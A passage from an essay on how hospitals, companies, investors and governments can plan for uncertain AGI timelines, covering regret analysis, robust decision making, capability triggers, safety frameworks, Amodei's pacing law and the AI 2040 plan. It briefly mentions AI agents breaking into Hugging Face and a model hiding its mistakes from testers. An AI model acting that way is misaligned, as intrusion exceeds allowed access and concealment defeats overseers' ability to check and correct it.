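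They also argue on political grounds that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts their freedom, and that reasonable people don't have to accept one that rests only on a forecaster's opinion.

This argument is strong for forecasts of extinction, but it is narrower than it may seem. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to companies using extinction forecasts privately, and they think governments can use forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects. One such milestone forecast is the chance that software will read scans unaided within ten years. Many similar forecasts predicted slower progress than occurred, but people could at least check them against what happened.

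The usual reply is that people who refuse to state probabilities still use them. *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* quotes Scott Alexander's story of a president who learns that a flying saucer will land within a day. The president has no statistical model of alien visits, but would probably alert the military and would not alert the banana plantations. Alexander concludes that the president must think the aliens are more likely to attack than to ask for bananas. Similarly, in the worked example, an organisation that expects no warning and doesn't prepare is acting as if p were below 10%.

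Molly Hickman, who worked for Metaculus, makes this reply to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were "negligible", and they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Hickman points out that these are also forecasts, made without numbers, and that people interpret words like "negligible" very differently. Numbers also make it easier to follow a changing situation. In the weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, some articles said outright that it would not, while Metaculus's estimate of the probability of an invasion rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. This example favours forecasting, although AGI, unlike war between neighbours, has no precedent.

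The machine-learning researcher Vaden Masrani, who wrote *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, rejects Alexander's conclusion. Masrani thinks the president would come up with options, ask advisers to criticise them and choose the one that survived best, without using probabilities. When a friend asked for advice about leaving a job, Masrani asked whether the friend could go part-time or take a leave of absence, instead of comparing the value of staying with the value of going.

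Masrani is right that inventing a better option often matters more than weighing the existing ones, and letting medical students specialise later is one such option. But once an organisation has settled its options and their costs, choosing between them commits it to a view about p, though only about which side of the threshold p is on. If the threshold is 18%, a planner who puts the chance between 20% and 60% can prepare now without settling on an exact figure.

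A planner can give a probability without claiming to know much. As Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, people can say 50% both for a fair coin and for one they suspect is biased in an unknown direction. The difficulty comes when a planner's range runs from, say, 5% to 40% and the threshold for acting falls in the middle. For AGI within ten years, many people's range is at least that wide.

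### Choosing by regret

A planner with such a range can compare regrets instead. Regret is the difference between the loss from a choice and the loss from the best choice, given what happened. In the worked example with no chance of a warning, if the event comes, an organisation that prepared loses 110 and one that did not loses 200, so failing to prepare brings a regret of 90. If the event never comes, preparing brings a regret of 10. A planner who wants to minimise the largest possible regret would therefore prepare.

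The rule implicitly assumes a probability. In this example, following it means preparing whenever preparation costs less than half the loss it would prevent. A planner who minimized expected costs would do the same if they thought the event had a 50% chance of happening. The rule stays the same even when the true chance is one in a million, so a ministry that applied it to every conceivable catastrophe would soon run out of money. Regret is a reasonable guide when people agree that an event is a serious possibility but disagree about how likely it is. They need another way to decide which events are serious possibilities.

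### Testing a plan against many futures

Engineers and policy analysts often plan for things they can't forecast, such as rainfall in 2070. Lempert, a RAND researcher who helped develop robust decision making, a method for this kind of planning, calls the situation "deep uncertainty". Under deep uncertainty, people don't know, or can't agree on, how likely the possible futures are or what their actions would lead to.

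Robust decision making starts with a plan, whereas the usual approach is to predict the future and then choose the best plan for it. Analysts use a computer model to test the plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for what the failures have in common, change the plan to deal with it, and test it again. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, present this as an alternative to planning for a single best-estimate future. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, warns that the quest for predictions can be "counterproductive and sometimes dangerous".

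We can try a small version of the test on the worked example by adding a third plan, in which the organisation pays 3 now to shorten its lead time and then waits. It can then act on a short warning that would otherwise come too late. Suppose its managers want to lose no more than 120 if the event comes and to waste no more than 5 if it doesn't.

| Plan | Event with no warning | Event with a short warning | Event with a long warning | No event |
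|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | 110 | 110 | 110 | 10 |
| Wait | 200 | 200 | 110 | 0 |
| Shorten the lead time, then wait | 203 | 113 | 113 | 3 |

None of the plans meets both goals in every future. Preparing now fails only if AGI never arrives, and shortening the lead time fails only if it arrives without any warning. The managers can therefore stop arguing about when AGI will arrive and ask whether it could arrive without warning. If they think it could, they might look for a fourth plan that does the cheapest part of the full preparation now.

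Planners still have to decide which futures to test. If they include a takeoff that destroys every institution within a week, every hospital plan fails and the test can't help them choose between plans. Leaving that future out means judging that it is very unlikely or that the hospital couldn't do anything about it. The method therefore still needs some forecasting, though much less than the usual approach.

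*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends robust decision making for policy on the most advanced AI. It argues that policies based on contested forecasts tend to fail, either because people can't agree on the assumptions and end up in gridlock, or because they are overconfident and the future turns out differently. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) gives similar advice to public bodies because nobody agrees on how AI will progress up to 2030.

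### Plans with triggers

An adaptive plan takes some actions now and postpones others until an observable sign chosen in advance, called a trigger, appears. London's flood plan works roughly like this. According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, the agency checks a set of indicators every five years, including the rate of sea level rise and the condition of the defences, and updates the whole plan every ten.

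A diagram in *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* shows how to choose when to decide. The planner starts from the sea level at which new defences will be necessary and subtracts the rise expected during the lead time. Suppose the old defences will be inadequate once the sea has risen 60 cm, the sea rises 5 mm a year, and new defences take 30 years. The sea will rise 15 cm in that time, so the planner has to decide by the time the rise reaches 45 cm. If the sea might rise 10 mm a year, the planner should decide by 30 cm to be safe.

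AI is harder because its indicators don't rise by a steady amount. Suppose an organisation wants to be ready when AI can complete tasks that take a person a working year, or 2,000 hours. If the time horizon doubles every d months and the lead time is L months, preparation has to begin when the horizon reaches

2,000 / 2^(L/d) hours

| Lead time | Start when the horizon reaches (doubling every 4 months) | Start when the horizon reaches (doubling every 7 months) |
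|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 250 hours | 610 hours |
| 2 years | 31 hours | 186 hours |
| 5 years | 4 minutes | 5 hours |
| 10 years | less than a hundredth of a second | 50 seconds |

METR's estimate in November was 40 hours. If the faster trend continues, an organisation that needs two years to prepare should have started already. One that needs ten years should have started when the best AI could only do tasks that take a person less than a hundredth of a second, which nobody could have recognised as a sign. Triggers based on AI capability are therefore useful for preparations that take a year or two. An organisation that needs longer has to shorten its preparations or act on judgement before there is a clear sign.

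Measures of how much AI is used may give more warning than measures of what it can do, because hospitals and regulators change more slowly than models do. The hospital's trigger might be that software has matched its own radiologists on a random sample of scans for six months in a row. The plan should also name who must then act and what they must do, so that the result leads to a change in staffing.

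### Four futures for one hospital

In One Useful Thing, Mollick advises preparing for several futures and lists four. They might look like this for a hospital's radiology department.

- If AI reaches a plateau, software goes on marking suspicious scans and drafting reports about as well as it does now. The hospital still spends years learning to use it properly.
- With linear growth, software learns to handle another kind of scan every year or so, and a doctor still signs each report.
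- With exponential growth, software reads most scans cheaply and reliably within a few years, leaving doctors with the odd cases.
- With AGI, software can do all the intellectual parts of a doctor's job.

The hospital can then take each of its choices through all four. The judgements in this table are illustrative.

| Choice now | Plateau | Linear growth | Exponential growth | AGI | Pays in all four? |
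|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have radiologists read a random sample of scans without software, and compare | Shows where the software fails | Shows which scans to hand over | Shows when checks can stop, and keeps skills alive | Same | **Yes** |
| Agree who is responsible for the software's mistakes | Pays | Pays | Pays | Pays | **Yes** |
| Repair weak computer security | Pays | Pays | Pays | Pays | **Yes** |
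| Convert old records so that any software can read them | Pays | Pays | Pays | AGI could do it more cheaply | No |
| Limit software contracts to two years | Loses a discount | Pays | Pays | Pays | No |
| Halve the training places for radiologists | Causes a shortage | Causes a shortage | Probably pays | Pays | No |

The hospital can start on the three actions marked "Yes" without settling any argument about AGI. They are fairly cheap, but they don't determine how many radiologists to train. If the hospital did only these, it would keep its training places by default, and so would be betting that neither exponential growth nor AGI is coming soon. For decisions like that, it still needs an estimate of p, a comparison of regrets or a shorter lead time.

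A weakness of Mollick's list is that it mixes rates of progress with an outcome, AGI. Exponential growth might well lead to AGI, so a planner shouldn't treat them as mutually exclusive. The four scenarios also need not be equally likely. Since Mollick wrote in 2024, time horizons have kept doubling every few months, which is evidence against linear growth. Progress could still plateau, but with much more capable software than he had in mind.

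### The claim that AI ends scenario planning

IMD's *Why the future of AI marks the end of scenario planning* (2023) argues that exercises like this are obsolete. Its author, the management professor Stefan Michel, recalls that Shell developed scenario planning about 50 years ago to deal with one main unknown, the price of oil. He lists 24 technologies that interact with AI, from quantum computing to wearable devices, and reports ChatGPT's calculation that they can combine in 16,777,239 ways. No firm could follow them all. (The figure is also impossible. A list of 24 items has 2²⁴ subsets, or 16,777,216, even if one counts the subset with nothing in it.)

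The correct number would be just as unmanageable, but planners don't need to track the combinations. A hospital can plan for software that reads scans without knowing whether better chips or better algorithms will make it possible. Mollick's example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. Gordon Moore based his original prediction partly on a technology that failed, yet the trend continued because engineers found other ways to sustain it. Shell could likewise plan for high and low oil prices even though, as Michel himself says, the price depended on a set of other developments.

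Michel recommends that firms learn by doing instead of using scenarios, and groups the advice under six headings: educate, embrace, execute, evolve, explore and evaluate. This is good advice about software that a firm can try this month and drop the next. But the hospital can't find the right number of radiologists by experiment, because the results would take ten years.

### RAND's advice to governments

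Sarma and colleagues apply many of these ideas to policy, mainly for the American government. They begin with the common argument that preparing too little for AGI would be far worse than preparing too much. If AGI comes in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, the harm could be severe and obvious. If it comes in 2050, an early start will have produced some experts and testing laboratories, which are useful anyway.

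They think this argument underestimates the harm of preparing too much. Badly designed rules could protect large companies from smaller rivals and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never attempted. Taken far enough, the argument would also justify almost any spending on safety. So they recommend starting with what is useful on any timeline, such as government expertise, the ability to test AI systems, and forums where countries can coordinate. If a policy makes sense only on a short or long timeline, officials should state that assumption so they know when to reconsider the policy.

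They then match the timing of each kind of policy to the evidence.

- Security policy should respond as soon as a dangerous capability exists. Officials therefore need access to models before release, and should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines.
- Support for research, skills and infrastructure should continue steadily whatever the forecasts, because stopping and restarting is expensive.
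- Help for workers can wait for visible effects on jobs and wages, but the machinery for delivering it cannot. Retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years to set up.

In the worked example's terms, w is low for dangerous capabilities and usually higher for job losses. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that waiting for visible effects might fail if AI suddenly automated a broad range of office work. Workers might then have no comparable jobs to retrain for.

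To follow events, they suggest five indicators.

| Indicator | What to watch | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on unfamiliar problems | Tests that memorising can't pass | Whether present methods are enough for AGI |
| Automation of AI research | The share of research tasks that AI does | Whether AI will speed up its own development |
| Economic usefulness | Productivity, and use beyond trial projects | How long adoption takes |
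| Spending on computing | The cost of training, and whether more computing still helps | Whether larger models bring diminishing returns |
| Sensitive capabilities | Tests involving cyberattacks, biology and autonomous operations | Whether knowledge has become the ability to act |

Some of these indicators have moved quickly since the report came out in April 2026. The report placed leading models well below expert level on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) gives the best score as 94% by September. The report also found that models had limited ability to carry out complex operations on their own, and three months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The economic indicator has moved much less. This pattern fits capability growing fast while adoption lags, so it supports acting early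 on security more than on jobs.

Sarma and colleagues seem to give conflicting advice about triggers. (Language models drafted most of the text, which the researchers then checked and revised.) In the summary, they call for concrete triggers, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. In a later chapter, they warn against "trip wires" that set off automatic responses, because thresholds are hard to define in advance and people will dispute what it means to cross one. The two passages are compatible if a trigger leads to a review rather than directly to a new policy.

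Their own examples show why the warning is sensible. METR's November estimate is one doubling short of two-week tasks, but it is for tasks that AI completes at a 50% success rate. Officials could argue for months about whether that counts as completing projects. The other threshold is no clearer, because the acceleration at Anthropic is consistent with AI doing either less or more than half of the research there.

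*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* argues that a lack of commitments is more dangerous, because without signposts and responses agreed beforehand, governments may be paralysed in a crisis or improvise. Sarma and colleagues argue against relying on thresholds, because AI has already passed professional exams and beaten benchmarks designed to last for years without any dramatic change in policy. But nobody had promised to act when AI crossed those thresholds, so the lack of response is weak evidence about thresholds that come with a commitment.

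One possible compromise is to set a deadline for the decision without settling it in advance, as London's flood plan does by requiring a choice of barrier by 2040. A government could likewise promise that a named minister will decide within 90 days of a trigger, and that a stricter rule will take effect if the minister doesn't. The minister could still use judgement when a measurement is ambiguous, but would find it harder to put off the decision.

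Even a good process may be too slow. Sarma and colleagues note that some heads of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. If those forecasts are right, many of the preparations Sarma and colleagues recommend would not be ready in time. They conclude that governments should begin at once with whatever they can finish quickly. For example, a government can within months give its own experts access to unreleased models, while a new unemployment insurance system would take years.

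## What companies, investors and governments have planned for

Organisations' purchases, contracts and commitments are better evidence of what they expect than their leaders' statements, because a data centre costs billions of dollars and takes years to build, whereas a chief executive can announce AGI in a sentence. These commitments also show what the organisations would lose if they were wrong.

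### Amazon's land and servers

Matt Garman runs Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. In a June 2026 Platformer interview, *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*, he explains how AWS decides what to buy in a year when it plans to spend about $200 billion, mostly on AI infrastructure.

AWS secures land and power three to five years ahead, when Garman knows least about demand. He is comfortable with this because AWS can resell land it doesn't need in five years, perhaps at a 10% loss, and he thinks there is very little chance that the world will need less electricity by then. Servers are harder to resell because they go out of date, so AWS commits to them only three to six months ahead, when it has a good idea of demand. Customers often promise to use them for three to five years.

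Garman therefore does not need to predict when AGI will arrive. If AI advances faster than he expects, AWS will run short of servers and lose some sales, but it will already have the land and power to add more.

The plan is more exposed to a slump in demand for AI. A 10% loss on land is plausible for one seller in a normal market, but if demand collapsed, AWS's competitors would be selling land too. Customers might also be unable to keep their commitments. OpenAI's agreements with AWS are worth up to $100 billion, and if a slump left AWS with idle servers, OpenAI would probably not have enough money to pay for them.

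### Why Anthropic does not buy all the computing power it can

Early in 2026, Amodei told Patel he had a hunch that his "country of geniuses in a data center" was one to three years away. Patel asked why Anthropic wasn't then buying as much computing power as it could, since such a workforce would be worth trillions of dollars.

Amodei replied that he was fairly confident about the technology but less sure how soon customers would pay for it. Revenue might follow one, two or conceivably five years later, but a company has to reserve data centres a year or two before it uses them. Anthropic's revenue was then about $10 billion a year and had been growing tenfold annually. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027, so Anthropic could order $1 trillion a year of computing to match. If revenue then came to only $800 billion, Amodei said, "there's no hedge on earth that could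 stop me from going bankrupt".

The order would have to be right about growth to within a few per cent:

| Yearly growth in revenue | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | Shortfall against a $1 trillion bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | $100 billion | $1 trillion | none |
| 8-fold | $80 billion | $640 billion | $360 billion |
| 5-fold | $50 billion | $250 billion | $750 billion |

Todd calculated that the leading AI companies were growing at an eightfold rate in early 2026. That would be one of the fastest expansions in business history, but it would still ruin a company that had counted on tenfold growth. A company that orders too little has to turn customers away, but it survives. Amodei therefore bought enough for what he calls "pretty strong upside worlds", but not enough to serve all the demand in the very best ones.

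Amodei could be this cautious and still believe his own forecast. Someone who is 90% sure of a profit should still refuse a bet that bankrupts them the other 10% of the time. His purchases reflect how large an error he can afford, and he would buy about the same amount if he expected the geniuses a year or two later.

Patel objected that if existing firms were slow to hire the geniuses, the geniuses could start their own companies or work on improving AI. Amodei answered that a company gains much less from its second $500 billion of computing than from its first, and gains nothing if it goes bankrupt before the geniuses arrive. This is a good defence of the purchases, but a "country of geniuses" that might take years to pay for its electricity and chips is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's picture of slow diffusion than the phrase suggests.

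Each company can also be cautious without the industry as a whole being cautious. Amodei estimated that AI companies together were building 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and that this was roughly tripling each year, which might mean 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, that would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. If the revenue came late, most of these companies would face the shortfall at the same time, and Garman would find it hard to resell his land.

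### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, their contract licensed Microsoft to use only technology short of AGI and let OpenAI's board decide when AGI had arrived. OpenAI wanted to prevent any single investor from controlling AGI. But as Microsoft's investment grew past $10 billion, these terms meant that a vote by OpenAI's board could cut Microsoft off from what would be OpenAI's most valuable product.

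Microsoft and OpenAI have repeatedly changed the role of AGI in their agreement. Under the leaked terms that Hanna and Bender criticise, AGI depended on the ability to generate $100 billion in profit. This replaced the board's opinion with a financial threshold that doesn't measure intelligence. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if AGI came sooner, but OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel confirmed AGI. In April 2026 the companies removed that condition, so OpenAI's payments now continue until 2030 regardless of its technological progress, subject to a total cap.

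Five months after the last change, Brockman said he thought OpenAI had reached AGI. Under the 2019 terms, the same opinion from OpenAI's board could have ended Microsoft's rights to Astra. Lawyers would then have had to settle whether OpenAI had reached AGI, which Brockman and Goertzel disagreed about.

The original clause between Microsoft and OpenAI treated AGI as a recognisable event and let a party that stood to gain decide when it had happened. The companies ended up using calendar dates instead, which are hard to dispute. A hospital drafting a long contract for scan-reading software could likewise have it expire on a fixed date, or when software meets a measured standard on the hospital's own scans. Removing the word "AGI" from a treaty between dozens of countries would be much harder than changing the clause was for Microsoft and OpenAI, because only two parties had to agree and both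 wanted certainty.

### What interest rates imply

Investors who lend money for thirty years are also planning for a particular future, whether or not they have thought about AI. Economists often describe the real interest rate, which is the rate after subtracting inflation, with the equation

r = ρ + γg

Here ρ is how much people prefer spending now to later, g is the growth rate of their consumption, and γ is how quickly an extra dollar loses value to them as they get richer. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save, and would rather borrow and spend some of that wealth now. They can't all borrow at once, so interest rates rise until enough people are willing to lend.

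With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, growth of 2% a year implies a real interest rate of 3%, while explosive growth of 30% a year implies a rate of 31%.

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish applied this reasoning to AI in a 2023 essay and a later paper. They compared real interest rates in several countries with forecasts of economic growth, and found that rates tended to be higher when forecasters expected faster growth. They also pointed out that fear of extinction should raise rates, because people save less if they don't expect to live to retirement. Investors who expected transformative AI soon should therefore have demanded high real rates, whether they foresaw rapid growth or extinction. Real rates were not high, so the three economists concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI for decades.

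Halperin repeated the argument in September, after Huang declared that Astra was AGI. In Roytburg (2026), *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, Halperin gives a rule of thumb that each extra percentage point of growth adds about a point to real rates. If growth were going to reach the 10% or so that some AI leaders talk about, real rates should be near 10%. They have risen by three to four points since 2021, but they started below zero, so they are still roughly what the rule implies for an ordinary economy.

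Share prices are harder to interpret. Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the first trading day after Huang's announcement, while those of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, rose 15%. Halperin notes that AGI could lower Nvidia's share price. If interest rates rose sharply, profits expected far in the future would be worth less today. Competition might also keep AI companies' profits low, as it did for Uber and Lyft.

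The interest-rate test is good at detecting confidence but bad at detecting a modest probability. Suppose investors think there is some chance that growth will jump to 30% immediately and stay there, and that it will otherwise remain at 2%. With the same ρ and γ, the equation's underlying theory gives these real yields:

| Chance of 30% growth | Ten-year bond | Thirty-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
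| 10% | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 9.3% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 31% | 31% |

A 10% chance of the most extreme boom in history raises the thirty-year yield by less than half a percentage point, because investors value a bond mainly for the futures in which they will need the money. If growth explodes, they will be so rich that the bond's payment hardly matters, so its price depends almost entirely on the ordinary future. We can therefore infer from present yields that few investors are confident of explosive growth, but many could still give it a one-in-ten chance. In the earlier worked example, that chance was enough to justify preparing when no warning is likely.

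Other influences on interest rates can easily hide an effect of half a percentage point. Central banks raised rates after 2021 to fight inflation, and governments borrowed heavily. Halperin acknowledges that investors frightened by AI might move into government bonds, which would push yields down when, according to the theory, they should rise. If the gains from AI went mostly to the owners of AI companies, people who expected to lose their jobs would save more, which would also lower rates.

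Markets can also be wrong. American share prices reached a record on 19 February 2020, four weeks after China locked down Wuhan. A trader who thinks real interest rates are much too low can bet on a rise, but the bet pays off only when other investors change their minds, and the trader may lose money for years before then.

If investors are wrong, long-term lenders will lose money. A bond that makes a single inflation-adjusted payment in thirty years, bought at a real yield of 2.5%, would lose 88% of its value if real yields rose to 10%. The holder can sell the bond on any working day, but not at the old price once everybody has noticed the boom.

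### Safety frameworks and a broken trigger

The leading AI companies have conditional plans, which they call safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. Each company tests its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. If a model crosses a threshold, the company has to add stronger safeguards before releasing it, and sometimes before training it further. The companies don't need to forecast when a model will cross a threshold, because the safeguards depend on what the model can do.

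The triggers have had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter security and filters for a new model, Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model crossed the threshold for biological weapons, but it acted because it could no longer rule that out. Acting on doubt is a sensible answer to the complaint that people will argue endlessly about whether a threshold has been crossed.

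Anthropic made the most demanding promise in its 2023 policy, committing to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle, whatever its competitors did. The company removed that unilateral commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped while others raced ahead. In the new policy, Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and promises regular public reports on risk.

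Kaplan's reason is serious. If the most careful company stops and the others continue, the most capable models will come from less careful companies. But this was just as true in 2023. Anthropic seems to have assumed then that by the time the promise became hard to keep, competitors would have made similar promises or governments would have required them. Neither happened, and Anthropic dropped the promise as its models were approaching the higher thresholds.

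A trigger is weak if the organisation that has to bear the burden of the response can also rewrite the rule. Anthropic's frameworks have worked for safeguards that took some money and a few weeks, but failed for the one that might have put the company behind its competitors. London's flood planners don't face the same temptation to rewrite their triggers, because no rival city gains if London builds its barrier on time.

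### Amodei's proposed law

A law could solve that problem by binding every company at once. Amodei called for the industry to slow down in September 2026, and on 30 November he set out what legislation might contain. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Amodei (2026), rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but says AI companies need to slow down enough to get through a dangerous stretch safely. According to Parekh (2026), *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They have five parts:

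- Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin to train a frontier model or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a release or further training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee, much as bank supervisors do.
- A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one.
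- Models that crossed set capability thresholds could not go ahead without matching improvements in safety and security.

The last part resembles the promise that Anthropic had dropped nine months earlier, but a regulator would enforce it on every company. In Stanton (2026), *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Amodei argues that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone, since one company that didn't go along with the others could endanger everyone.

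Anthropic has taken some of these steps alone. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones, and it has postponed training its next model from November until January. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei may extend the delay if he is not satisfied by then. Parekh notes that Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. That is at least candid after what happened in February, but it also means the steps are not a reliable basis for planning.

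Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but the waiting period would probably add less time than that. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the proposal in the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. A 60-day wait at every new AI model delayed superintelligence by 126 days in total, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Each day of waiting added 2.6 days of delay in the 14-day case and 2.1 in the 60-day case, so a 90-day wait would probably add no more than about six months.

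These figures depend on a model from a group that has just had to revise its forecasts drastically, but the reasoning doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. The waits would add up to years only if companies fell a long way behind during each one. The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher about the 14 days. In September he compared Amodei to someone driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h who proposes to slow to 50. In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he changes the proposed speed to 85 km/h.

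But a wait would also give the outside testers two or three months with a model before it influenced its successor. If they found that it was hiding its mistakes, for example, the company could fix the problem before the successor inherited it. For this purpose, the wait only has to be longer than the tests.

### Sacks's objection and others

David Sacks calls the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to keep out smaller ones. He argues in VandeHei and Allen (2026), *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, that the costs are fixed, so big laboratories can absorb them, but that the rules do not work for the many small custom models businesses are adopting.

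The objection to fixed costs is correct in general. If the assessments, tests and evaluators cost $50 million a year, they would take half the revenue of a $100 million firm. But a firm that size is not training frontier models. In Amodei's illustrative figures for Patel, training the next model costs $10 billion, and $50 million is 0.5% of that. If the law covers only companies at the frontier, it does not apply to the small custom models.

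Sacks would have a stronger case if the boundary moved. Computing gets cheaper every year, so a law that defined the frontier by a fixed amount of computation would gradually cover smaller firms. A law that defined it relative to the best current models would avoid this, but it wouldn't cover small models that had become dangerous. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models, especially ones anyone can download and alter. Legislators would have to choose between these problems, and Amodei doesn't choose between them in his outline.

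Sacks prefers product liability to a system of approvals, according to Constantin (2026), *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". Liability suits someone who doubts the forecasts, since companies pay nothing unless harm occurs. But it works badly for the largest disasters. A company can't pay out more than it is worth, so it has little financial reason to treat a disaster that would bankrupt it differently from one a hundred times worse.

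Other critics distrust Amodei's motives. The political commentator Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he asked everyone to slow down. Investors' reaction gives this suspicion some support. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the delay, and Parekh puts the rise at about 8%. A delay that makes the company more valuable is weak evidence of good faith. But rules that would let a government block Anthropic's own training would be an odd request if profit were the only motive, and their merits don't depend on who suggested them.

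Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) that nobody knew what "pacing" meant, so its supporters and opponents were arguing about different things. Amodei's essay proposed a definite mechanism twelve days later, but the phrase "significantly greater capabilities" leaves much of the difficulty unresolved. METR's estimates of a model's time horizon can easily be wrong by a factor of two. A company that wanted to avoid the wait could also release its improvements in small steps and say that none was significant.

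Amodei's law would do little harm if he is wrong about fast progress. Few models would be much better than the last, so companies would seldom have to wait, and Congress could repeal the law. If progress is as fast as he expects, the law would provide several months of extra time and much better information about what the companies were doing.

### AI 2040

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors think several months is far too little. Their "Plan A", the central recommendation of *AI 2040*, is unusual in planning openly for superintelligence. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, one year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived, and delay it until 2040. AI Futures Project describes the deal as a recommendation and its effects as predictions.

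Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that neither country trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat.

1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. The few companies that design and make them are nearly all in the two countries or in places they strongly influence.
2. They trace existing chips through customer records and electricity use. The plan's authors expect to find 98.5% of them.
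3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side's inspectors can see what the other is training.
4. They set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it together. Companies go on training and selling models below the ceiling, and publish their research.
5. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI about as capable as the greatest human experts, and keep it in secure data centres. They use it to work out how to make superintelligence safe before anyone builds one.

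Alexander gives several reasons why the delay can't last forever. Arms-control agreements tend to collapse, as the nuclear deal with Iran did within a few years. Better chips and algorithms will eventually let a small laboratory train a dangerous model, and then inspectors could no longer find everyone who might do it. A country might also have hidden 1.5% of its chips. According to the plan's calculations, a secret project with that much computing would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.

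This last estimate is somewhat doubtful. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms have recently brought gains of about threefold a year. At that rate, in just under four years the hidden 1.5% of chips could match what the country's entire stock can do today, and the plan would have everyone publish their algorithms, which a hidden project could then use. Progress should be slower under a ceiling, because researchers need large experiments to find better algorithms, but the decade of safety depends on progress being much slower.

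In his post on *AI 2040*, Hotz objects to the whole plan, calling it "world government with sci-fi characteristics" and comparing the control of chips to Franklin Roosevelt's confiscation of gold in the 1930s. He wants people to run AI on their own machines, with nobody able to make it refuse a request. Rodriguez and Cox, in their summary of the plan, answer part of this. Each country would regulate its own companies and let the others check, so there would be no single world regulator. About 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres, so inspectors could mostly ignore home computers. But they could do so only while those computers were too weak to matter, and Alexander concedes that stopping technological progress entirely might take measures that look authoritarian. Hotz's own proposal has a larger gap, because an AI that never refuses its owner would also help an owner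 who wanted to make a biological weapon.

Amodei's essay and Plan A differ mainly over how long it would take to make superintelligence safe. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls the essay a step in the right direction, but thinks many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks a domestic law can't be enough. If a year or two would do, as Amodei hopes, the United States might fit the slowdown within its lead and would need China's agreement much less. Nobody has made a superintelligence safe before, so neither side has evidence of how long it takes. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei mostly asserts his optimism without arguing for it.

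Alexander says that if AI is heading only for some impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is "wrong about everything" and the plan hardly matters. Part of the plan would indeed be harmless if superintelligence was never close. A ceiling that no model reaches restricts nothing, and Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, a small amount compared with what Amazon spends in a year. But two governments would have gained control over who may own advanced chips, and governments do not always give up such powers when they are no longer needed.

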